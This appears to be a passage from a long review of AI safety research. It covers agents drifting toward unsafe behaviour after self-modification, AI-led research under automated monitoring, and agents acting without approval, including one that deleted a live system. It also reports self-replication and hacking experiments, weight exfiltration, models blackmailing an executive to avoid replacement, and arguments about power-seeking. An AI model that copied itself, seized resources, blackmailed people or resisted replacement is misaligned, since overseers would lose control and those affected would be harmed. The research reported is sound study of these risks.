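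The researchers also studied agents that changed their memory or their workflow, the sequence of steps in which they use the language model. One agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and stored the strategies that had worked. Another system searched for the workflow that did best on programming exercises. The researchers then asked both for harmful code and tried a simple fix for each. They told the first agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and they added a safety reminder to the second system's workflow.

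| What changed | Response to requests for harmful code | Before | After | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow generated three answers and picked one, which looked innocent because it is a sensible way to write better programs. But the selection step favoured detail, so it chose fully working malicious code over a harmless simulation.

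Memory could also fail suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job of 100 rounds, the agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, then collapsed rather than declining gradually. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. The agent was tested with ten questions every ten rounds, so the result shows that sudden failure can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

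Agents were also careless with tools. When they reused a tool they had written for one task on a more sensitive one, the result was unsafe in about two thirds of cases. When the researchers offered them software with hidden malicious code, even the most cautious model refused only 7% of the time. Prompting it to assess the software's safety before deciding raised its refusal rate to 69%, so much of the problem was that the model did not check for safety without being told to.

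*SEABench* (2026) criticises the study for comparing agents before and after without establishing that the self-made changes caused the failures. This criticism is fair for some of the results but weaker for one of the memory experiments, where models behaved unsafely in most of 40 test cases when they had a memory of past successes and in none when they had no memory. That experiment is good evidence that a misleading memory can override a model's training, but it does not show how often agents acquire such memories on their own, because the researchers wrote the memories themselves.

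### AI systems that help build AI systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without people. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, with level 3 meaning that AI collaborates with people under close direction, but none had reached level 5.

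All of these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic derived them from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes, so 26% could mean only a small saving in time if Claude leads the quick tasks and people are still needed for the slow ones.

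Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks each action before it takes effect, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a human. Staff therefore depend heavily on the automated checks, and a fault that those checks miss is unlikely to turn up in the 50 cases.

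*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of this increase. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would speed up all the other risks, or feared that institutions would not adapt in time.

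Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but doubts about explosive growth were common. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Some company researchers said that academics had not seen the progress up close, and some sceptics said that companies exaggerate to please investors.

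Many respondents expected companies to keep their best research systems for internal use. The abstract reports 17 of 25, while the detailed results report half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. Keeping these systems internal would limit outside inspection, because outsiders could not use them to run tests.

The interviews are more useful for their arguments than for their totals. The figure of 20 out of 25 is not a reliable estimate of the share of all AI researchers who hold this view. The researchers invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk for up to an hour were probably more interested in the subject than those who did not. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from a training programme in AI safety.

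### Hayes and Drexler

Pat Hayes told Kruel that he put the chance of a rapid rise at zero because a learning engine is still the same engine after it has learned something. He argued that machines that learn become better informed, as people do, but not more intelligent.

The experiments partly support him. The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its language model, which limited what it could achieve. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, the weights changed by a fixed method. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score with the same model, so a system can gain a lot of ability without a new one. *Hyperagents* went further, because its agents improved part of the procedure for making improvements. The distinction is also hard to draw inside a neural network, where training stores knowledge and skill in the same weights.

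Even if Hayes is right about intelligence, his point is little reassurance about safety. The agent that stored its bug-fixing strategies went from refusing 99.4% of harmful requests to refusing 54.4%, even though its weights did not change.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued that new AI capabilities do not require self-modification. In his picture of AI as a set of services, people can use AI tools to develop, test and release new systems.

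Drexler is right that self-modification is not necessary for progress. Companies have made their models far more capable mainly by training new ones, with people in charge. His approach would also solve much of the certificate problem, since a company could test each new system and then release it in a fixed form. But the system would have to stay fixed after release, and customers want agents that remember what they have learned. The approach also depends on people really directing the development. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads a quarter of the work on its successors, which makes it harder to say whether people are building a new system with AI tools or an AI system is modifying itself with human help.

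## Acting on other computer systems without approval

The harm a faulty system can do depends partly on its connections to other machines and partly on whether it keeps to what its owners agreed to. Writers on AI often use the word "autonomy" for both without distinguishing them. For example, a program that rewrites its own pricing rules has no effect in the shops until a new price reaches a till. A manager who has to enter each price by hand can stop a bad one, but if the program sends prices straight to the tills, customers pay them before anyone at head office has looked.

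### Unmediated and unilateral

The trading program mentioned earlier is unmediated but not unilateral, because its owners agreed to automatic orders. Agents built on language models may already do similar work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to rate almost a million actions by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk. A group of actions described as cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

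A chatbot with no tools can do the reverse, acting without approval while touching no other computer. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot persuades a customer to double his dose, though its developer has forbidden it to advise on doses. The customer takes the pills himself, but nobody responsible for the chatbot agreed to the advice. A real case may come close. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a news report of a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot hinted to a child that he should kill his parents, though a hint is less than persuasion. Cutting the network connection would stop the trading program but not a chatbot like the pharmacy's.

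Many cases fall in between, because owners rarely spell out everything they consent to. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. The system's owners presumably had not agreed to an outage, but the agent was doing the repair they had assigned.

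Bollinger and colleagues build their two threat models around this difference. In the first, an agent escapes from the computers where its developers run it and acquires resources on its own. In the second, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent does more than it was authorized to do. After a literature review and 14 expert interviews, they judged in June 2026 that escape requires abilities that current systems had not fully shown but were quickly approaching. The second scenario requires no new abilities, so they want monitoring to start with it.

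### A scale of autonomy

Mitchell and her co-authors, all at the AI company Hugging Face, sort agents into five levels by how much the model decides what the program does. They adapted the levels from earlier work. The bakery examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | What the model controls | A bakery program at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Summarises yesterday's sales |
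| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | Passes a complaint to the refunds team or the recipes team |
| Tool call | How a prepared function runs | Looks up flour prices for dates it picks |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, and whether to go on | Keeps checking suppliers until it finds a cheaper one |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, plus new code that it writes and runs | Writes its own ordering program and runs it |

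Mitchell and colleagues then examine how moving up the scale of autonomy affects fourteen values, such as accuracy, efficiency and privacy. They see both more benefit and more risk for efficiency, and growing risk for privacy, safety and security. An agent with access to someone's bank account to shop for them could also empty the account. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can open routes that developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they recommend systems that leave people some control.

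They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and it took people comparing separate warning systems to discover the mistake. This is a good argument for requiring a human check before an irreversible action, but a much weaker one for actions that a person can undo in a minute.

Mitchell and colleagues based their claim that risk rises with autonomy on research literature, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, so it is a reasoned judgement rather than a measurement. Their scale also leaves out what a system is connected to. A tool-calling program with a bakery's bank password could lose more money than a fully autonomous agent on an isolated computer. Many systems now qualify for the top level, because the table includes any agent that writes and runs code, as coding agents routinely do. Elsewhere, the paper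 limits that level to code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent that its owner confines to one folder would not count.

Mitchell and colleagues report that supporters of full autonomy say it would help people understand human intelligence and make up for human error and irrationality. Some add that AGI would be fully autonomous by its nature, so ruling out full autonomy also means giving up AGI's hoped-for help with hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over AGI too, but this assumes that AGI without full autonomy is possible, which the objection denies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper with a rival five-level scale, offers them some support. Its framework is meant to help developers set an agent's autonomy to suit its use, and if they can do that, a more capable model need not be more autonomous.

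In industry, the case for autonomy is usually more practical. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), which argues against autonomy, describes a widespread assumption that less human involvement is better in itself. Anthropic makes the more careful argument that people can oversee an agent without approving every action, provided they can step in when it matters. New users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening.

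In the wider sample of customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions, and 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Human involvement appeared to be lower for highly complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). These figures come from a company that sells the agents, and Claude classified the actions.

### Faster than anyone can read

People can intervene only if they notice a problem in time. Suppose an agent acts every two seconds and a careful reviewer needs twenty seconds to check each action. The reviewer can check one action in ten, or one in 200 if she is responsible for twenty such agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that people cannot approve each action in long chains of actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who review an AI system's decisions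 tend to trust it more than they should.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the reviewer also gets worse at the job, because users who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. A user who has stopped reading still gives formal approval, but the agent might as well be acting without it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also expect people to lose, over time, the skills they would need to catch a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's failures as the machine becomes more capable.

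Mitchell and colleagues point out a real difference between search engines and agents: a search engine gives its user a page to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan. People may still get used to agents, as they did to search engines. The evidence for lasting damage to people's skills is weaker, because part of it comes from users' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI help. But even if reviewers keep their skills, agents can act faster than people can review their actions.

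### Many machines, money and other agents

Speed matters more when an AI system can reach many machines. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow, because agents act fast and can work across several systems at once. A clerk who mistypes a supplier's code spoils one order, but an agent with the same wrong code can enter it in the order system, stock list and accounts of every shop within hours. Intrusion detection software may not help, since the agent is using the access its owner gave it.

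According to the earlier paper by Mitchell and colleagues, technology companies at the start of 2025 were holding back agents that could make purchases by themselves because they feared what might happen to customers' accounts. An agent that can pay could rent computing power without breaking into anything. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a machine able to run a fairly capable open-weight model rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day for one copy. Many small online businesses earn that much. The agent would still need a way to pay and an account with the cloud provider, and investigators could use either to trace it.

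When agents work together, one agent's output often becomes another's input without a person reading it. This can cause failures without any bad intent, such as when one agent leaves out a detail that the next one needs and the next one doesn't request it. A hostile instruction can also pass between agents this way. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which planted text, but not the models themselves, spread from one AI application to another. Agents also messaged one another in one of the 2026 incidents described below.

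### Copies that survive a shutdown

Switching off a machine stops the agent running on it, unless the agent has set up an independent working copy somewhere else. An independent copy needs the model's weights as well as the agent's scaffold. If an agent copies only its scaffold to a hundred machines and still relies on a model that a company runs on its own servers, all hundred copies will stop when the company turns off the model.

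For this reason, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested models with published weights. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave each of 32 systems a general-purpose scaffold and told it to replicate itself, without saying how. To succeed, a system had to create a separate copy that ran on a target device, had the same functions as the original and could answer requests. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as the models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.

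With ten trials per system, 10% means a single success, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. The systems also worked in containers, sealed-off compartments on one physical computer, and already had access to the target device. So the experiment tested whether they could install themselves on a machine that was open to them. Pan and colleagues did see some systems copy themselves without being told to, after finding signs during another task that people planned to shut them down. Those cases show that systems can copy themselves without instruction, but not how often they would.

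RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, breaks self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights, installing them on new hardware and staying in operation. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 types of task. A model earned credit if at least one of ten attempts worked, so a score above 50% doesn't require the model to succeed on most attempts. If attempts are independent, a 7% chance of success on each gives a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. The tests also didn't require the model to do the parts in sequence. A system that completes each of four stages half the time would complete all four about 6% of the time.

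In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined these steps in one test. They told an agent to break into a second machine that had a deliberate security flaw, copy a model and its scaffold onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The last column of the table counts refusals as failures.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all runs |
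|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Strictly speaking, only the Qwen models replicated, because the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and could not copy themselves. Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring ability, since Air and colleagues found that models that refused one wording of the request often accepted another. The last column better shows how models respond when someone simply asks.

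The researchers also tested whether the model could spread through a chain of machines. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies then spread to Finland and India, with each break-in using a different flaw. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. This was a single completed chain, and the larger Qwen model's results in separate tests suggest that such chains are likely to fail. That model succeeded in 19% of first steps, 9% of second steps and 6% of third steps, again excluding refusals. At those rates, with one try at each machine, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

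A system can try more than once. The number of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one new copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. That takes at least 17 attempts on suitable machines at a success rate of 6%, and two at 81%. Each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, which Air and colleagues compare with a median of ten days before a company detects an intrusion. The larger model may be detected sooner than a typical intrusion, because its files total about 119 gigabytes and running it keeps expensive hardware busy. But companies that work with AI routinely move files of that size.

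### Would it work on a defended network?

Critics rightly say that the environments in such tests were easier than real networks, and Air and colleagues give much of the detail themselves. Their targets had one simple flaw each and none of the usual defences, such as web application firewalls or intrusion detection software. The login details the agent needed were stored inside the application, where real websites rarely keep them. The agent was also told which machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, it would have to find a machine that it could reach and break into, and that had the right graphics processors, which only a small share of internet servers have. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle.

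More recent evidence has narrowed the gap for breaking into systems. Air and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found and exploited real security flaws and escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. The breaches of 2026, described below, reached the systems of real organisations. Neither involved setting up an independent copy of the model, and none of the replication studies tested an agent against people trying to remove it, so the critics' objection still stands for those steps.

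It would be unwise to rely on this for long. The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study date from early 2026, and later ones would probably do better on the same task. It is harder to say how much better they would do against a defended network, because exploiting one obvious flaw doesn't show that an agent can get past several layers of defence.

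Every agent in the May 2026 study was also following instructions. Its actions were unmediated but not unilateral, since the researchers had asked for them. Air and colleagues treat a system that replicates on its own initiative as a separate threat model with further barriers. The most capable models do not have ready access to their own weights, so such a system would have to steal or recreate them, and it might need specialised hardware to run them. It would also need a lasting motivation to replicate, which Air and colleagues write that current systems may lack. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw success on its replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but observed no spontaneous attempts.

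Models have tried to copy themselves in situations that researchers set up. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus had been trained on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, it copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In another experiment, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under pressure in their work. These results are evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on the situation. That is only partly reassuring, because nobody can test every situation in advance.

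The barriers may also fall. Air and colleagues suggest that a system could switch to a smaller model that runs on ordinary hardware, much as the Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen. The task and the scaffold would then survive, but a different and probably weaker model would do the work. That might make little difference to the people trying to shut the system down. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in the rules they use to decide on safeguards and releases.

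Dependence on a few suppliers still limits what an escaped agent can do in practice. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the most advanced models run through a small number of cloud providers, which could notice unusual traffic from such an agent. A provider can also cut off a copy that relies on its servers, but not an open-weight model running on somebody else's machine.

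## Competition with humans

An escaped agent that steals server time leaves less for the people who paid for it. An AI system can also compete with people without escaping or stealing, and the bakery chain's pricing program could do so in three different ways.

Suppose a retail chain uses an AI program to raise profits. Competition with humans could arise in three ways. The first is a conflict of goals. The program uses computing time meant for the payroll, because more computing helps it raise profits, and it works around the manager who tries to stop it. The second is selection. The chain tries twenty programs and keeps copying whichever earns the most. After a few years, every surviving program overcharges customers who don't check their receipts, though nobody designed one to do that. The third is economic substitution. The chain hands over pricing, then ordering, then hiring, because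 the program costs less than a manager. Eventually, nobody at head office can run the business without it.

Only the conflict of goals requires a misaligned agent. People can lose money and control through selection and substitution even if every system starts out doing what its owner asked.

### From goals to conflict

To get from the chess robot in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* to a real conflict between AI systems and people, a defender of his argument needs five claims:

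1. The system pursues goals.
2. Resources and continued operation would help it reach almost any goal.
3. It will therefore try to obtain them.
4. It will try hard enough to take them from people who object.
5. It will succeed often enough to matter.

The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on the middle steps of the argument for an existential catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Pursuing some power is also very different from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently, which the argument requires.

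Under this threat model's definition, an agent that takes over a hospital's servers to finish a calculation is competing with people, whether or not it would ever want to rule them. Thorstad's strongest objections are to the catastrophic version of the threat, though the bank example also applies to the hospital's servers.

### A theorem about keeping options open

The best-known attempt to prove part of the argument comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The agent's goal is a list of these rewards, and it always follows the best possible plan. Power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, which they define as

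POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and γ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to the next step's reward relative to the present one. R(s) is the reward for being in s, V* is the total reward from the best plan starting there, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the current state. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

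Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state for good, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two. With nine states, its power is 9/10.

The theorems compare states by shuffling the rewards assigned to them. For example, an agent that cares only about the long run might be able to settle in one of three states: off, A or B. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these states, and "off" gets the highest in only two of them. In the other four, the best plan avoids shutdown. If the agent had 99 alternatives to being off, avoiding shutdown would be best under 99% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this and apply it to Pac-Man. Staying alive is best for the player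 under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score, because it can lead to thousands of states, while "game over" is only one.

The proof covers the usefulness of options and the avoidance of shutdown, but not taking resources from others, which Turner and colleagues offer as a conjecture. They acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking in their sense disempowers other agents. The proof also assumes that agents plan perfectly, which no real system does, although Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over.

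### Objections and replies

Thorstad answers the theorem with a thought experiment that replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so engineers could solve the problem by offering the agent a Dreamland. If a clever agent would instead see that these states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what clever agents do, and the argument that they would avoid shutdown depends on counting states.

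He also doubts that shuffled rewards reveal much about a real agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street could in principle have had many worse values, such as wanting to rob or blackmail her, but that doesn't mean the person only narrowly avoided having them. Upbringing made some values far more likely than others, and training does the same for an AI system. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by noting that designers try to specify good rewards, though they add that it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

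In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tests the argument under its own assumption that nobody knows what a superintelligent agent wants, so that its desires are in effect a random draw. He finds that such an agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its current desires and choices that leave it more options later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

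The tendency to favour actions that leave more choices for later can even work against survival. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Roulette opens up more possible futures, so an agent with random desires is likely to play, despite a one-in-six chance of dying. More options and more safety often coincide in practice, but the theorem about options doesn't show that an agent will favour survival.

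Gallow shows that instrumental reasoning alone does not establish that catastrophe is the default outcome, but he does not show that building an agent with random desires would be safe. In a one-off decision between two actions with different consequences, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is seizing a power station. With three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

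The main reply to Gallow is that nobody intends to build an agent with random desires. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, notes that his negative results depend on random desires, whereas people, training data and technical limits will shape the goals of real systems. This helps both sides. A company can train an agent to respect other people's property, but companies also want agents that make money and finish long projects, and resources are useful for those tasks.

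Two of the usual instrumental goals, goal preservation and self-improvement, are disputed even among critics. Gallow accepts a tendency towards preserving desires, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. On self-improvement, Bales and colleagues cite the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it could not control its improved successor's goals. On that argument, a system that cared about its goals would face the same alignment problem as its developers.

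Critics also find it odd that the agent in these stories is clever enough to overpower humanity but too obtuse to see why it shouldn't. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this the wise fool problem. In the later paper, he describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It rejected giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, and explained why. This is good evidence that language models understand such objections, but weak evidence about what they would do, because a model that condemns a plan in conversation might still carry it out. Bales and colleagues make a similar point about people, noting that many capable leaders have threatened large parts of humanity without any prolonged self-examination.

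### Trade or seizure

Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. An agent that wants more computing power has to weigh similar considerations, and it can usually pay for what it needs.

Suppose an agent can earn money and rent computing power worth 40 units to it. It could instead break into a data centre and take power worth 100 units. If the break-in fails, its owner will cut its existing allowance, a loss of 20. With a probability p of success, the expected value of seizure is

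100p − 20(1 − p) = 120p − 20

At a 40% chance of success, seizure is worth 28, so the agent does better by trading. At 60%, seizure is worth 52, so the agent does better by seizing. The break-even probability is 50%, where both options are worth 40. In general, it is (T + L)/(S + L), where T is the value of trade, S the value of successful seizure and L the loss from failure.

| Situation | Chance of success above which seizure pays |
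|---|---|
| As described | 50% |
| A surviving copy carries on, so failure costs nothing | 40% |
| Better terms raise the value of trade to 70 | 75% |
| The agent counts the harm to people as a cost of 60 if it succeeds | None |

At a 45% chance of success, the agent with a surviving copy would seize while the original agent would still trade, though it is no smarter or greedier than the original. The last row puts numbers on Thorstad's bank example. Success there is worth only 40 to the agent, no more than trade, so the agent would gain nothing by seizing even if success were certain.

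Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the agent calculates carefully and estimates its chances accurately. An agent that overestimates its chances will attack when it should have traded, which would harm the data centre even if it also harmed the agent.

### The case for cooperation

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, because these rights would make trade more attractive. At present, a company can promise to pay an AI system and then delete the system, which has no legal recourse. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first, much as in a prisoner's dilemma, where two parties both end up worse off because neither can trust the other. Enforceable contracts would allow many small deals, and each side would have a reason to honour them because cheating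 would mean losing future deals.

In the example above, three deals worth 40 each are worth more than one successful break-in. But an agent that takes over a data centre may keep it for years, so the value of seizure can grow along with the value of trade. The proposal works best while seizure is risky and people still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. Property rights would also give AI systems a lawful way to accumulate resources, which is the behaviour that worries Omohundro, so the proposal may reduce violent conflict while helping AI systems replace people in the economy faster.

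Abram Demski, one of Kruel's respondents, expected AIs to cooperate with people for reasons unrelated to the law. He pointed out that a human-level AI is easy to copy once someone has written it. By the time the first one was old enough to think about world domination, he expected many versions with different goals to be working in many places and cooperating with people more than with one another. Any AI that turned on people would then have to deal with the other AIs too.

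Demski also thought people could socialise such a system, at least if it could change its own goals. If people withhold what the system wants whenever it behaves badly, it may find it easier to adopt goals closer to theirs than to keep calculating what it can get away with. Using self-modification as a safeguard is an unusual and attractive idea, but Demski acknowledged that it works only if the system is not yet good at hiding its feelings. Wei Dai, a reader, objected in the discussion below the interview that the system might plant a time bomb in its own code that restores its old goals once nobody can punish it.

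His argument about peers has held up better than most predictions of the time, since companies now run very large numbers of agents. Their numbers alone do not make these agents rivals, though. Thousands of copies of one model share the same training and may share the same faults. Bales and colleagues think large numbers could be dangerous, because cooperating copies could gain power that no single copy could.

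### Blackmail in a test

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which 16 models from several companies faced a conflict with the people in charge of them. In the main scenario, the model manages e-mail for a fictional company, can send messages without approval, and has instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The e-mails it reads show that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace the model with a system that has different goals.

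Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, which weakens the argument that models that understand morality will act on it. Explicit instructions not to do this made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

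The researchers also tested whether models would leak company secrets. They varied two pressures, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goal and the company's. Either pressure alone could lead some models to leak, but the models almost never did when neither was present. The pressures therefore caused the behaviour, which fits the instrumental-goal argument better than the idea that these models had a general tendency to misbehave.

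The set-up was contrived, which is a good reason not to treat the 96% figure as a forecast. The affair and the replacement appear close together in a small set of e-mails, the model has few other ways to protect its goal, and a model trained on many thrillers may recognise where such a plot is heading. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said it had seen no evidence of this kind of behaviour in real use. However, the artificial set-up explains the results less well. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. If the model had merely been playing along with an obvious fiction, it should have resorted to blackmail more often when it concluded that it was being tested.

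Later models did much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reported almost no such behaviour in these scenarios. But the model's remarks about being tested had also become very common during training, and it misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed some of the internal signals linked to recognising a test. The improvement is probably partly real and partly due to the test becoming easy to spot.

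### Selection

An AI system can also displace people without wanting anything from them. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection acts on anything, living or not, that meets three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers release many versions, build new ones from old ones and copy those that do well.

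A small advantage is enough for a trait to spread among AI agents. If 1% of a company's agents use a trick that lets them earn more, and their numbers grow 10% faster each month than those of the other agents, they will make up half of the total after about four years. The trick could be better planning or hiding bad news from customers. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that deceive, gain power and spread at others' expense. He calls such systems selfish in the biological sense, which refers to effects rather than motives. He also doubts that the usual routes to cooperation in nature will protect people. For example, animals that return favours do so because they need each other, but for AI systems, other AI systems may become more useful partners than people are.

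In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that the history of AI looks more like the breeding of dogs than the evolution of wolves. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and have often chosen docile ones. People similarly choose which AI systems to copy, and can favour obedience even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems very dangerous if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

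Boudry and Friederich are right that human choice can steer selection away from selfishness, but only for traits that people measure, and only while somebody can afford to turn down a version that earns more. The comparison with breeding is persuasive, but breeders select for what they can see. They gave pugs flat faces because buyers liked them, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. A closer example is the coding agent that earned a perfect score by deleting the markers in its log, because people had designed the selection procedure and it still favoured cheating.

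### Handing over decisions

People can lose control even if the AI systems they choose are honest and obedient. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, and people will have fewer ways to make them do it.

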